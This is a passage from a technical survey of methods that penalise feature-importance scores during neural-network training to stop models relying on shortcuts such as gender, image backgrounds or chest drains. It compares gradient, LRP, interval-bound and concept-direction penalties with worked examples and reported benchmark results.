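Penalising every logit separately, as the original LRP penalty of Bassi and colleagues does, restricts how much the model can rely on $x_2$ while still meeting the limit. Training can still move to the logits $(x_1 + x_2/2,\; -x_2/2)$, where each gradient on $x_2$ is half as large as the gradient of the difference. But if no logit has a gradient larger than $c$ in magnitude, the difference between two logits has a gradient of at most $2c$, so a developer who wants a limit of 0.1 on the difference can set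 0.05 for each logit.

Scoring the difference between the two logits removes the problem, because anything common to both cancels. The Selective version by Bassi and colleagues does this in the last layer by replacing each class's weights with the difference between two classes' weights before passing relevance down. With two classes, the log-odds it explains equal the difference between the logits.

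With more than two classes, the log-odds combine several logit differences, which can cancel. For logits of $(t,\, -t,\, -3)$, the third class's log-odds have zero slope at $t = 0$, although $t$ decides between the first two classes. A safer method is to choose one reference class and score the difference between its logit and each of the others. If all these scores are zero, the scores for every other pair of classes are zero too. The sum of log probabilities that Ross and colleagues penalise is also unaffected when all the logits shift by the same amount, but its gradient can vanish on the decision boundary.

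### Raising the largest score

When a program divides each score by the largest one, as Picchiotti and Gori do, training can meet the limit by raising another feature's score. If gender's score stays at 0.4 while the score of the top feature, income, rises from 2 to 4, gender's importance after the division falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

Such a fall can be a real improvement. If a bank approves everyone who scores above a fixed threshold using the model $2x + 0.4t$, where $x$ is income, being a man adds as much to the score as 0.2 extra units of income. In the model $4x + 0.4t$, it adds only as much as 0.1 extra units, so gender decides fewer cases if incomes are spread evenly around the threshold.

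But the data may contain income twice, for example as a monthly and an annual figure that the bank has put on the same scale. Call the second column $x'$. The model

$$4x - 2x' + 0.4t$$

gives every customer the same output as $2x + 0.4t$, because $x' = x$ in every record. Its largest score is 4, so gender's importance has halved without any change in a single decision.

Limits on unscaled scores have the opposite weakness, since a network can meet them by shrinking all its gradients together. Heo and colleagues measured both kinds of score on images with a digit in one half and a decoy that revealed the label in the other. After training with a gradient penalty, the typical gradient on the decoy half was only 0.0023, but this was 26% of the gradient on the digit half. After training on ranges of altered decoys instead, the decoy gradient was 6.7, but this was only 5% of the digit gradient.

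The first network would meet an absolute limit of 0.01 but fail a relative limit of 10%, and the second would do the reverse. Neither network had learned to ignore the decoy. When the decoys were misleading, their accuracy on the worst digit was 46% and 48%. Combining the two training methods raised it to 95%.

One remedy is to choose the divisor before training and keep it fixed. Bach and colleagues describe a version of this for display, which divides by the largest score across a whole set of images. A developer could calculate that number from an ordinary model. Another remedy is to keep the total score of the permitted features within a range, as Bassi and colleagues do for the foreground of an image. They take the mean $M$ and standard deviation $S$ of the total relevance in an ordinary network, and set the range from

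$$C_1 = \max(M/5,\; M - 3S) \quad\text{to}\quad C_2 = \min(25\,C_1,\; M + 3S).$$

With $M = 10$ and $S = 2$, the range is 4 to 16, so the foreground total can still grow fourfold without penalty. This growth cuts the relative score of an unchanged background to a quarter. Recording the unscaled scores as well would reveal this.

### Using other features that carry the same information

A model can also stop using the gender column and get the same information from another column. Suppose a column $p$ is 1 for 90% of men and 10% of women. If training changes the model from $a\,t$ to $a\,p$, gender's score falls from $a$ to 0. This score is faithful, because switching the gender code no longer changes the model's output. But the average difference between men's and women's outputs falls only from $a$ to $0.8a$.

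To detect this, the lender has to compare the model's outputs between the two groups, as Picchiotti and Gori did for race on the Adult income data, because checking the gender column more carefully cannot reveal it.

Picchiotti and Gori propose penalising each column in proportion to its correlation with gender, but this can miss combinations of columns. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be two independent columns, each equal to 0 or 1 with the same probability, and suppose that a person is a man exactly when the two values differ. Then $t = |p_1 - p_2|$, so a model can compute gender perfectly from the two columns. Yet neither column is correlated with gender, so the penalty on each is zero. Picchiotti and Gori suggest entropy-based measures for future work, but these would have to be applied to columns jointly, because each column alone carries no information about gender here. A model that predicts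 gender from all the other columns together can find such combinations.

Images also contain proxies. Erasing the background of an X-ray before classification is one way to stop a network from using it. Bassi and colleagues found that a network trained this way to detect COVID-19 still used shortcuts such as the borders of the lungs and the erased area itself. Its F1 score on X-rays from other hospitals was 0.65, higher than an ordinary network's but well below that of the network with the LRP penalty.

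Information can also move between positions inside a network. Grad-CAM scores positions in a late layer, where a position over the lungs may already contain information from outside them. Bassi and colleagues report that a network trained with a Grad-CAM penalty learned to produce maps that hid its use of the background. In their three-breed dog test, its F1 score was 0.94 with the background shapes from training, 0.45 without shapes and 0.10 with misleading ones. These scores were about the same as with no penalty. The method did resist the background shortcut in the test with 120 breeds, so the failure is hard to predict.

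LRP follows relevance all the way back to the pixels, which makes it harder to hide information in this particular way. LRP penalties have been described as immune to this problem, but the networks $f$ and $g$ show that a feature can determine the output and still have an LRP score of zero.

Sometimes the penalty is meant to make a model use other features. When Ross and colleagues made a network switch between two equally predictive rules for coloured images, the change was gradual, with the network using a mixture of both rules over a wide range of penalty strengths. Whether such a change solves the problem depends on the new feature. A diagnosis model that stops relying on the chest drain has improved if it now uses the collapsed lung, but not if it uses the dressing that holds the drain in place, which is another shortcut.

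### When a zero score does mean no reliance

For a linear model, one gradient is enough, because it equals the feature's weight at every input. The score must still describe the output that matters. The models in the shared-shift example were linear, yet a score based on one logit was misleading. If the score is gradient times input, the developer also has to check people whose code isn't 0, because the score is zero for everyone whose code is 0, whatever the weight.

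For a nonlinear model, the gradient has to be zero along the whole path between two values. With all other features fixed, the change in output is the sum of the slopes on the way:

$$f(1) - f(0) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial t}\,dt .$$

If the size of the gradient never exceeds $c$, the two outputs differ by at most $c$, and if the gradient is zero throughout, they are equal. For a feature with a longer range, the bound is $c$ times the distance between the two values. A gradient limit of 0.1 on a loan amount in thousands of euros therefore still allows the output to differ by as much as 2 between loans of 5,000 and 25,000 euros.

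The same reasoning applies to a group of masked features. Ghitu and colleagues derive that if the gradient on the masked features is at most $\delta$ everywhere within a distance $\epsilon$ of an example, changing those features by up to $\epsilon$ changes the output by at most $\delta\epsilon(1 + \epsilon/2)$. Adding up the slopes gives the simpler bound $\delta\epsilon$, which is 0.1 instead of 0.15 when $\delta = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 1$. Their extra term comes from the claim that a bound on the gradient also bounds the curvature, which is false in general. For example, $0.001\sin(1000x)$ has a gradient of at most 1 but a curvature of up to 1,000. Their main conclusion still holds because the simpler bound does not need this claim.

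The distance checked around each recorded value has to cover the whole change of interest. For a full switch of gender code, it must be 1. Checking within 0.5 covers only half of a woman's path from one code to the other, and the data may contain no man with the same income, age and job whose range would cover the other half.

Checking features one at a time can also miss a joint effect. The function $\mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is 0 at $(0, 0)$. Raising either feature alone to 1 leaves it at 0, and the gradient is zero along both paths, but raising both gives 1. A guarantee that a model doesn't rely on a watermark or a chest drain therefore has to cover every combination of pixels that can change together.

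For LRP, the guarantee depends on the rule. If the biases keep their share of the relevance, the basic rule gives a ReLU network the same scores as gradient times input. A score of zero for every $t$ between 0 and 1 then means that the gradient is zero and the output does not change. The positive-only rule does not give this guarantee. In the model $f(t) = 2 - t$, the contribution of $t$ is never positive, so its score stays at zero while the output falls from 2 to 1 as $t$ goes from 0 to 1.

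A result that holds for the people in the training data also may not hold for new applicants, whose other features differ. It holds for everyone only if the gradient on gender is zero for every possible applicant, and then the output does not depend on the gender column at all. The lender could get the same guarantee by deleting the column. An importance limit is more useful when some influence is acceptable, or when the features to ignore vary between examples, as the background does in photographs.

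## Making scores steadier during training

Penalising the input gradient at the training examples does not constrain it at other inputs. Researchers have tried to address this by making the whole function smoother, controlling the gradient in a region around each example, or penalising changes in the output. Some of these methods only reduce how much a feature's score changes, which does not necessarily reduce the model's reliance on that feature. For example, a linear model has the same gradient at every input, even if it relies heavily on a feature such as gender.

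### Smoothing the whole network

Gradients change quickly where a function curves sharply, so Dombrowski and colleagues reduce the curvature in three ways. They use weight decay, which penalises large weights. They replace the ReLU with softplus, a smooth activation whose setting $\beta$ determines how sharply it bends. They also add a curvature penalty to the training loss, using the squared size of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives.

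A network with one hidden neuron, $f(x) = v \cdot \mathrm{softplus}(wx)$, shows how weight decay differs from lowering the softplus parameter $\beta$. The network's slope is at most $|vw|$ and its curvature at most $|v|w^2\beta/4$. With $v = 2$, $w = 5$ and $\beta = 4$, these limits are 10 and 50. Halving both weights lowers them to 2.5 and 6.25. Lowering $\beta$ to 1 instead reduces the curvature limit to 12.5 but leaves the slope limit at 10. Weight decay therefore also restricts how strongly the model can respond to legitimate features.

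Calculating the full Hessian takes one backward pass per input value, which is 3,072 for a small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) describes the exact calculation as very time-consuming. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate its size with a random vector $u$, whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1:

$$\|H\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|Hu\|^2, \qquad Hu = \nabla_x\big(u^\top \nabla_x f\big).$$

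If $H$ has 3 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, then $Hu = (3u_1, 4u_2)$. The squared length of $Hu$, averaged over random vectors $u$, is $9 + 16 = 25$, the squared size of $H$. Each random vector requires only two backward passes.

A lender who limits only gender's score does not need the estimate, because one extra backward pass computes gender's row of the Hessian exactly. That row contains the rate at which gender's gradient changes with each feature. However, a curvature penalty acts only at the training examples, whereas weight decay and softplus restrict the curvature everywhere.

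Dombrowski and colleagues tested the three methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with a single convolutional architecture that reached up to 88% accuracy. They added random noise to all 10,000 test images and compared the score maps before and after. The gradient maps changed significantly less in the smoothed networks, and least when training combined all three methods. The experiments also covered positive-only LRP, which makes them relevant to LRP penalties. But random noise is a much weaker test than a search for the worst change, and none of these tests measured whether the networks relied on a shortcut.

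### Why penalties at single points need smoothing

Heo and colleagues argue that a gradient penalty at the training examples works across the whole input range only if the model is very smooth. The gender example allows an exact calculation. Suppose the gradient is zero at both codes, 0 and 1, and the curvature never exceeds $H$. The slope can then rise to at most $H/2$ halfway between the codes before it has to fall again, so switching the code changes the output by at most

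$$\int_0^1 H\min(t,\,1-t)\,dt = \frac{H}{4}.$$

With a curvature of 4, the output can change by 1 even when both gradients are zero. To guarantee a change of at most 0.1, the curvature must stay below 0.4.

Heo and colleagues make the argument with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Its length scale is the distance over which a function typically changes. They derive a lower bound on how much the output changes when an irrelevant feature changes, even if the gradient on that feature is zero at every training point. The bound is small only when the length scale is large. The exact bound is doubtful because the derivation averages over length scales while treating a quantity that depends on them as fixed. The general conclusion does not depend on this bound, as the calculation for gender shows.

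Smoothing has a drawback because weight decay applies to the whole network. It smooths the effect of gender, but also the effects of income and loan duration, which may actually have sharp thresholds.

Experiments by Ghitu and colleagues suggest that much of the improvement from earlier methods came from weight decay. On Decoy MNIST, the digit images with a misleading grey patch, they varied both the weight decay and the share of training images with masks. For the plain gradient penalty and several related methods, accuracy depended strongly on the weight decay but did not vary with the share of masks. Before crediting the importance penalty for a good result, a developer should therefore also train a network with the same weight decay and no importance penalty.

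Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of an input smooths the score without smoothing the network. Ghitu and colleagues penalised this averaged gradient and got a worst-group accuracy of 85.3% on Decoy MNIST, compared with 85.4% for the plain gradient penalty. The averaged gradient can be misleading because opposite slopes cancel. For $f(x) = 25x^2$ at $x = 0$, the average gradient over symmetric noise is zero, but moving $x$ to 1 changes the output by 25. Averaging the squared gradients instead would prevent the cancellation.

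### Certified bounds on the gradient

*Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* calculates a range that is certain to contain the gradient at every input in a region, whereas checking individual points can miss the worst one, however many are checked. The method, interval bound propagation, replaces each number in the network with a lower and an upper bound, then carries the bounds forward to the output and backward to the input gradient.

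The function $f(t) = \mathrm{relu}(t - 0.5) - \mathrm{relu}(0.5 - t)$, for $t$ between 0 and 1, has two ReLU neurons. Each neuron is on for some values of $t$ and off for others, so its slope lies between 0 and 1. The gradient of $f$ is the sum of the two slopes, so the method bounds it between 0 and 2.

This range is correct but too wide. One neuron switches on exactly where the other switches off, so $f(t) = t - 0.5$ and the gradient is always 1. The method doesn't account for this because it treats the neurons separately. These errors build up through the layers, so the range can become too wide to be useful for a deep network.

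The same calculation works for changes in the weights, which matters when a lender plans to update a model. Suppose gender's gradient is the product of two weights, 2 and 0.3, in a neuron that stays on. If an update changes each weight by at most 5%, the gradient stays between $0.6 \times 0.95^2 = 0.54$ and $0.6 \times 1.05^2 = 0.66$, so a limit of 0.7 would still hold after any such update.

The bounds take about as much computation as four forward passes, and they are differentiable, so training can penalise the width of the range. Of the training methods tested on six datasets, from financial tables to colour medical images, only this one produced certified gradients on all six. However, it also makes the network less flexible. In a small two-feature example, enlarging the region made the network increasingly linear, and the most extreme setting produced a linear classifier.

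The width measures only how much the gradient can change. A linear credit model with a gradient of 5 on gender has a range from 5 to 5, so the width is zero. To limit reliance on gender, a developer has to penalise the end of the range furthest from zero, which is 5 here.

### Penalising changes in the output

Heo and colleagues avoid importance scores altogether. They change the masked features and require the model to predict the correct label anyway. If $m$ is 1 for masked features and 0 for the others, the loss for one example is

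$$\ell(f(x), y) + \alpha \max_{|\xi_i| \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x + m \odot \xi),\, y\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry, $\kappa$ is the largest allowed change in each masked feature, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the extra term. A network that is flat at both gender codes no longer escapes if $\kappa = 1$, because the region around each applicant then includes the other code.

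Nobody can calculate this maximum exactly for a large network, so Heo and colleagues tried averaging over random changes, using gradient steps to search for a harmful change, and using intervals to calculate an upper bound.

Random changes to masked features work badly when many of those features carry the same information. Heo and colleagues prove this for a linear model with $D$ irrelevant features, all equal to the label, and one relevant feature that equals the label plus noise of variance $1/K$. Training with standard normal noise on the irrelevant features gives each of them a weight of $1/(D + K)$ and the relevant feature a weight of $K/(D + K)$. With $K = 10$, the irrelevant features have 9% of the total weight when $D = 1$ and 90% when $D = 90$. The model can average out the independent noise on 90 features, so it still gets reliable information from them.

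This also happened on the digit images with a decoy in one half, where random changes gave a worst-group accuracy of 19.5%, compared with 51.4% for the search.

Choosing a score with better theoretical properties did not help. A penalty on integrated gradients, which account for the whole path from a baseline, reached only 17.6% on the worst digit, compared with 46.2% for a penalty on the plain gradient. Heo and colleagues do not explain this result.

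On photographs of plant leaves, where a model can use the background as a shortcut to predict disease, worst-group accuracy was 54.8% with ordinary training, 68.2% with the gradient penalty and 78.5% with the search. The test images had a constant colour in place of the background, so these figures measure the model's behaviour directly. On a separate set of skin images, training with the gradient penalty took 2.3 times as long as ordinary training, training with interval bounds took 2.2 times as long, and training with the search took 4.9 times as long.

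The skin images, from the ISIC collection, show why a further test is useful. About half the non-cancerous images contain a coloured patch, which is a shortcut for "not cancer". The network trained with the search was 99.0% accurate on non-cancerous images with patches, but its accuracy fell to 62.2% when Heo and colleagues painted over the patches with the image's average colour. The accuracy of the network trained with interval bounds fell from 98.5% to 81.6%. Both networks still relied on the patch, although the results after painting varied by about 17 points between runs.

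### Limiting the worst gradient in a region

Ghitu and colleagues apply the worst-case approach to the gradient. Their method is called R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons". The plain penalty acts on the masked gradient at the training example, and R4 penalises the largest masked gradient that any small change to the masked features can produce:

$$\ell(f(x), y) + \lambda \max_{\|\xi\| \le \epsilon} \big\| m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi) \big\| .$$

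As with the gender code, limiting the gradient along the whole path between two inputs limits how much the output can change. If $x'$ differs from $x$ only in the masked features, and the masked gradient has length at most $d$ everywhere on the straight line between them, then the output changes by at most $d\,\|x' - x\|$.

The distance grows with the number of features that change. In the linear example with 90 irrelevant features, each has a gradient of 0.01, so the masked gradient has a length of $0.01\sqrt{90} = 0.095$, which is within a limit of 0.1. But raising all 90 features by 1 moves the input a distance of $\sqrt{90} = 9.5$ and changes the output by 0.9. A developer therefore has to base the limit on the largest realistic change to the input.

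Besides its unnecessary curvature term, the derivation by Ghitu and colleagues takes a bound on how much the gradient changes and uses it as a bound on the gradient's size. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, prove a bound that keeps the two apart. If the masked gradient has length $g$ at the training example and changes at a rate of at most $\kappa$, the output changes by at most

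$$g\,\|x' - x\| + \frac{\kappa}{2}\,\|x' - x\|^2 .$$

With $g = 0.1$, $\kappa = 0.4$ and a distance of 1, the limit is $0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3$.

The same confusion affects the algorithms for R4. Ghitu and colleagues give three ways to approximate the maximum:

- The sampled version draws random changes to the masked features and keeps the worst result.
- The adversarial version searches for the worst change by gradient steps.
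- The certified version calculates an upper bound with intervals.

For images, the printed formulas for all three measure the distance between the gradient at the example and the gradient at the changed input, but the objective above requires the size of the gradient. For a linear model with a gradient of 5 on the shortcut, the objective is 5 but all three formulas give 0. Ghitu and colleagues infer from a small certified value that the prediction does not change with the masked features, but this linear model is a counterexample.

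Decoy MNIST itself allows such a solution. Let $s$ be the patch's shade on a scale from 0 to 9, and give digit $k$ the logit $2ks - k^2$. At $s = 3$, the logits for the digits 2, 3 and 4 are 8, 9 and 8, so the model predicts 3. It predicts the matching digit for every shade, and its gradients never change. The certified version learned to classify the digits well even when the patches were misleading, so the program probably also penalised the gradient's size. The version for text, in which training swaps known misleading words for one another, does use the gradient's size.

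A developer can repair the formulas by adding the plain gradient penalty, because the largest gradient in the region is at most the gradient at the example plus the largest change in the gradient. The adversarial search also needs a random starting point, because the printed version starts at the training example, where the change in the gradient is zero and gives the search no direction.

The table compares the methods tested by Ghitu and colleagues. The last column gives the average width of the certified range for the masked gradients on ISIC, so a lower number means a steadier score. Accuracies are percentages.

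| Training | Decoy MNIST: average | Worst group | ISIC: average | Worst group | ISIC: gradient range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9 | 22.4 | 82.0 | 51.7 | 0.42 |
| Plain gradient penalty | 92.2 | 85.4 | 72.5 | 63.0 | 0.002 |
| Averaged gradient penalty | 93.3 | 85.3 | 86.2 | 64.6 | 1.03 |
| Output bounds and gradient penalty | 93.1 | 88.1 | 83.3 | 70.9 | 2.88 |
| R4, sampled | 93.3 | 88.9 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 1.39 |
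| R4, adversarial | 93.5 | 89.5 | 85.7 | 66.7 | 0.40 |
| R4, certified | 97.0 | 94.7 | 85.4 | 71.5 | 0.90 |

On Decoy MNIST, certified R4 had a worst-group error of 5.3%, compared with 14.6% for the plain penalty. On ISIC, sampled R4 did best on both measures. No version is best on every dataset, though. On the plant images, sampled R4 had an average worst-group accuracy of 66.5%, with a standard deviation of 29 points between runs, while certified R4 reached 82.3% with a standard deviation of 1 point.

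The last column shows that a model can have stable scores and still perform poorly. The plain gradient penalty gave by far the steadiest gradients on ISIC, with a range about 250 times narrower than in ordinary training, but also the lowest average accuracy. Its gradients on the rest of the image, including the skin lesion, were just as steady, with a range of 0.002 compared with 0.45. Ghitu and colleagues conclude that this network had learned poorly from every part of the image.

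Sampled R4's range was more than 800 times as wide as the plain penalty's and three times as wide as in ordinary training. Its better accuracy on ISIC therefore probably did not come from steadier gradients, although loose interval bounds may distort this comparison. The results on Decoy MNIST fit the theory better. Certified R4 reduced the range from 497 to 0.93 on the masked pixels but only from 332 to 39 on the other pixels, so the network could still respond to the digit.

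Certified R4 kept its accuracy on Decoy MNIST when only a small share of the training images had masks. Masks that were too large did the most damage because they also penalised relevant features, while overly small ones had little effect.

Most of these networks were small. The Decoy MNIST network had a single hidden layer of 512 neurons and about 407,000 weights, and the ISIC network had five layers and about 4.4 million weights. When Ghitu and colleagues added or removed layers, Certified R4's accuracy dropped rapidly, while the certified gradient range stayed close to zero.

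They tested only the sampled and adversarial versions on two larger pretrained models, ResNet-18 (about 11 million weights) and the language model BERT (about 110 million). For BERT, they put the word "spielberg" before every positive film review in the training data and "jonah" before every negative one. On test reviews with one of these words inserted at random, worst-group accuracy was 0.1% after ordinary training, 64.7% with the plain gradient penalty and 83.0% with adversarial R4. The last two figures varied by 20 and 12 points between runs.

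### Consistent score maps in larger networks

Two methods from 2026 work on larger networks. Both train the network to keep its score maps the same when the image changes. Chen and colleagues use ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights. For each image, they search for a small change that raises the classification loss. They then penalise differences between the original and changed images in both the predictions and the Grad-CAM maps.

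Another term pulls the map towards a greyscale copy of the image, which is used in place of a mask drawn by a person. The copy is a crude guide because it treats a bright wall as more important than a dark dog in front of it. Training with human annotations instead raised one network's accuracy on a different collection of photographs from 46.6% to 56.8%.

The method improved resistance to deliberate changes. On the LabelMe photographs, accuracy under attack was 55.7%, compared with at most 7.3% for the other methods, and training took only 16% longer. But accuracy under attack was still 55.7% without the greyscale term, so the greyscale guide did not produce the gain. Chen and colleagues did not separately remove the term that keeps the maps consistent, and ordinary adversarial training of the predictions may explain most of the improvement. Their bound also applies to gradients, while their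 experiments use Grad-CAM maps.

Jiao and colleagues reran this method on ViT-B/16, an image transformer with about 86 million weights. ImageNet accuracy was 78.8%, compared with 81.4% for the pretrained network, and errors on corrupted images rose. They trained for only two epochs and were comparing the method with their own, so this is weak evidence that the method fails on transformers.

Their own method replaces gradient maps with a search. It divides the image into 16 regions and repeatedly selects the one that contributes most to the prediction, judging by the model's output with and without the selected regions. It then flips the image and penalises the network if the matching regions are no longer selected first and in the same order.

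Jiao and colleagues measured stability by the overlap between the decisive regions before and after a flip, with a penalty for very large regions. On ViT-B/16, stability rose from 0.14 to 0.27, while accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes fell by 0.28 percentage points. On ViT-L/16, which has about 300 million weights, stability rose from 0.15 to 0.23. Two earlier methods that align gradient-based maps left stability at 0.13 to 0.15 and lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 2.4 points.

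This comparison favours the new method because the same kind of search is used to produce its training targets and to measure stability. Accuracy on transformed images is a more independent test, and it rose only slightly, by 0.55 points on ResNet-50 and 0.33 points on ConvNeXt-B, averaged over crops, rotations, distortions and changes of scale. An epoch of training ViT-B/16 took 5.4 hours instead of 2.6.

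Neither method limits reliance on a particular feature unless someone supplies a mask. A network that always uses the same watermark can have perfectly consistent score maps, because flipping an image moves the watermark along with everything else in it.

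## Limiting reliance on features inside a model's layers

When an unwanted feature can't be marked on the input with a mask, developers can sometimes limit it inside the network instead, by penalising its importance in one of the layers. For example, nobody can draw a mask around the brightness of a photograph, and no particular word shows that a language model is agreeing with a user just to please them.

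### Concepts as directions

Each layer turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations. DINOv2 is an image transformer, and the last layer of the version discussed below produces 384 activations per photograph, which we can treat as a point in 384-dimensional space. If changing the background from land to water always moves this point in roughly the same direction, that direction represents the concept "water background".

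The simplest estimate of a concept's direction is the difference of means. Suppose a layer has two activations, which average $(3, 1)$ for photographs with water and $(1, 1)$ for photographs of the same birds on land. The difference is $(2, 0)$, and scaling it to length 1 gives the direction $v = (1, 0)$. A photograph with activations $z = (2.5, 4)$ has the coordinate $z \cdot v = 2.5$ for this concept. The same method works for "agreeing with the user", where the difference is between the average activations for replies that give in to an objection and for replies that do not.

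In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) penalised reliance on directions that represent features with no location in the image, such as extra brightness in X-rays of hands. The most extensive test is *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, published in 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire. Goodfire was testing its own method and has a stake in the result, because its *intentional design* programme depends on using interpretability to guide training.

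### Penalising a direction

The penalty treats the network as two parts, divided at the chosen layer. The encoder below it produces the activations $z$, and the readout above it turns them into a number $s(z)$, such as a logit. Training adds the average squared importance score, multiplied by $\lambda$, to the task loss. The table gives four of the scores in the Goodfire study and their average squares for a linear readout, $s(z) = w \cdot z + b$.

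| Score | Formula for one example | Average square, linear readout |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $\nabla s \cdot v$ | $(w \cdot v)^2$ |
| Gradient times input | $(\nabla s \cdot v)(z \cdot v)$ | $\mathbb{E}[(z \cdot v)^2]\,(w \cdot v)^2$ |
| Noise | $s(z + \xi v) - s(z)$, with $\xi$ random | $\sigma^2 (w \cdot v)^2$ |
| Shuffle | $s(z') - s(z)$, where $z'$ has another example's coordinate | $2\,\mathrm{Var}(z \cdot v)\,(w \cdot v)^2$ |

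Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $\xi$. As long as the activations vary along $v$, all four penalties are zero exactly when $w \cdot v = 0$, that is, when the readout ignores that direction. The penalties differ only by a constant factor, which can be large. If the coordinates are around 10, the gradient-times-input penalty is about 100 times as strong as the gradient penalty at the same $\lambda$.

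This guarantee requires a fixed encoder as well as a linear readout. A nonlinear readout can be flat at the recorded activations and steep between them, like the credit model that was flat at both gender codes. None of these tests used a penalty on LRP scores. The closest was a penalty on gradient times input, which equals basic LRP only in ReLU networks without biases.

With several classes, the developer also has to choose which output to score. If a concept raises one logit at a rate of 3 and lowers another at the same rate, the gradient of their sum is zero. Dreyer and colleagues therefore give each logit a random sign for each example. The combined gradient is then $+6$, $-6$ or 0, and its average square is $3^2 + 3^2 = 18$, so opposite effects add to the penalty instead of canceling.

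### Birds whose background always matches

For Waterbirds, Goodfire's researchers built a training set of 2,066 images in which every waterbird appears on water and every landbird on land. The labels therefore do not favor using the bird over the background to classify an image. The test set shows each of 256 birds on both backgrounds.

The estimate of the background direction used 64 other birds, also shown on both backgrounds, but not their class labels. Training all of DINOv2 with a penalty on the last layer gave worst-group accuracy between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the importance score, compared with 51.6% without a penalty. Penalties on an earlier layer, block 9, gave between 85.9% (gradient times input) and 93.8% (shuffle).

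These figures directly measure the network's behaviour on changed backgrounds, but the method needs the extra images. In the training set alone, the difference between water and land photographs is also the difference between waterbirds and landbirds, so penalising it would remove the feature the task is about. A developer with pairs of images that differ only in the background could also penalise the difference between the two outputs, without estimating a direction.

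### When the concept moves

If the encoder can change during training, it can move the concept to where the penalty doesn't apply. Let $c$ be the evidence from the bird and $b$ the evidence from the background, and suppose the activations are $(c, b)$. A readout with weights $(1, 1)$ outputs $c + b$. Penalizing the background direction, $(0, 1)$, changes the weights to $(1, 0)$ and the output to $c$.

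Suppose training changes the encoder so that the activations are $(c + b, b)$. The output is $c + b$ again, but the gradient along $(0, 1)$ is still zero. Changing the background now shifts the activations by $(1, 1)$. If the developer recomputes the direction, it becomes $(0.71, 0.71)$, and the gradient along it is 0.71, so the penalty is nonzero again. Weights of $(1, -1)$ would reduce the penalty to zero and restore the output to $c$.

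In DINOv2, penalizing a fixed direction also raised worst-group accuracy, but the encoder moved the background information to a new direction where the penalty did not act. Without a penalty, the background direction barely moved. When Goodfire's researchers recomputed the direction every 50 training steps, accuracy under the gradient-times-input penalty rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first update and stayed there. With 5,000 steps between updates, the background's importance grew back between updates, and accuracy dropped temporarily after each one.

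The faster the model's encoding of the concept changes, the more often the direction needs recomputing. The study shows that, in a simplified linear model, the new encoding initially grows in proportion to the correlation between the concept and the model's remaining errors. A strongly predictive shortcut therefore returns quickly, and a higher learning rate speeds this up. Dreyer and colleagues avoid the problem by freezing every layer up to the one they penalise, which keeps the direction valid but prevents those layers from adapting to the task.

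### Ignoring a concept or erasing it

Training can lower a gradient-times-input score by shrinking either the gradient or the input. If the gradient along a concept's direction is 0.5 and the concept's coordinate is 4, the score is 2. Halving either one lowers the score to 1, but halving the gradient makes the readout less sensitive to the concept, while halving the coordinate makes the encoder represent it more weakly.

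The gradient penalty does little to change the encoder. In a ReLU readout, the activations affect the gradient only by determining which neurons are on, so the derivative of the penalty with respect to the encoder's weights is zero almost everywhere. The readout used with DINOv2 had a smooth activation function, but the background remained readable from the activations when the gradient penalty was applied to the last layer. With a penalty on gradient times input instead, the average activations for land and water merged within each class of bird, and even a newly trained nonlinear classifier could no longer recover the background. The same penalty left the background readable in block 9, so it does not always erase the concept.

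Both outcomes stop the bird classifier from using the background, so a developer who wants only that may not care which one occurs. Erasure is a problem if another task requires the concept. For example, a hospital might want a diagnostic network to also report whether an X-ray shows a chest drain, without using the drain in its diagnosis.

The developer can prevent this by treating the coordinate as a constant when differentiating the penalty. Goodfire's researchers also tried letting a fraction of its derivative through. The background stayed readable until that fraction passed a threshold, then abruptly became harder to read. The threshold was lower for stronger penalties.

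### Choosing the direction to penalise

A direction that is good for detecting a concept can be a poor one to penalise. Let $t$ be the background, with $1$ for water and $-1$ for land, let $n$ be unrelated noise, and suppose the activations are $(t + n, n)$. The best detector cancels the noise by subtracting the second activation from the first, so its direction is $(1, -1)$. But a readout with weights $(1, 1)$ has zero gradient along that direction, although its output, $t + 2n$, depends on the background. The difference between the mean activations for water and land is $(2, 0)$. Penalising the gradient along this direction pushes the first weight to zero, after which the output no longer depends on $t$.

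*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports a similar two-dimensional test, in which logistic regression does not recover the true concept direction but a method based on how the activations change does. On Waterbirds, with a frozen encoder and a gradient-times-input penalty, worst-group accuracy was about 90% for the difference of means and about 80% for a logistic regression detector trained on the same images. It was lower for the direction that best separated the two backgrounds by a least-squares criterion, at 61% with a linear readout and 63% with a nonlinear one.

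Dreyer and colleagues measured the error in estimated shortcut directions. They added a known shortcut to images and compared the average shift in activations with the directions that several methods estimated. The direction from a method equivalent to the difference of means had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the true shift, where 1 means the same direction. Directions from logistic regression and three other common methods stayed below 0.6. Yet LRP maps of where each direction responded looked equally convincing for all three artificial shortcuts, so a plausible map is weak evidence that a direction is suitable for a penalty.

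Directions also make it possible to limit reliance conditionally, with a penalty that applies only when a certain feature is active. The Goodfire study did this with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Under one rule for photographs of golf balls, the readout was meant to rely on a watermark if there was one and on the ball otherwise. On images with a watermark, covering the watermark lowered the class logit by about 33%, and covering the ball lowered it by about 6%. On images without one, the readout relied on the ball.

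### The chest drain again

The X-ray test used 1,152 training images from the CheXpert collection, half with both a collapsed lung and a chest drain and half with neither. The encoder was frozen and the readout was linear, which is the setting where the penalties have the strongest theoretical support. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% without a penalty and 56.0% when the same readout was trained on data in which drains and collapsed lungs were balanced. The penalties closed most of this gap when they used a direction computed from images labelled for drains. Older methods that remove the direction from the activations also closed most of it.

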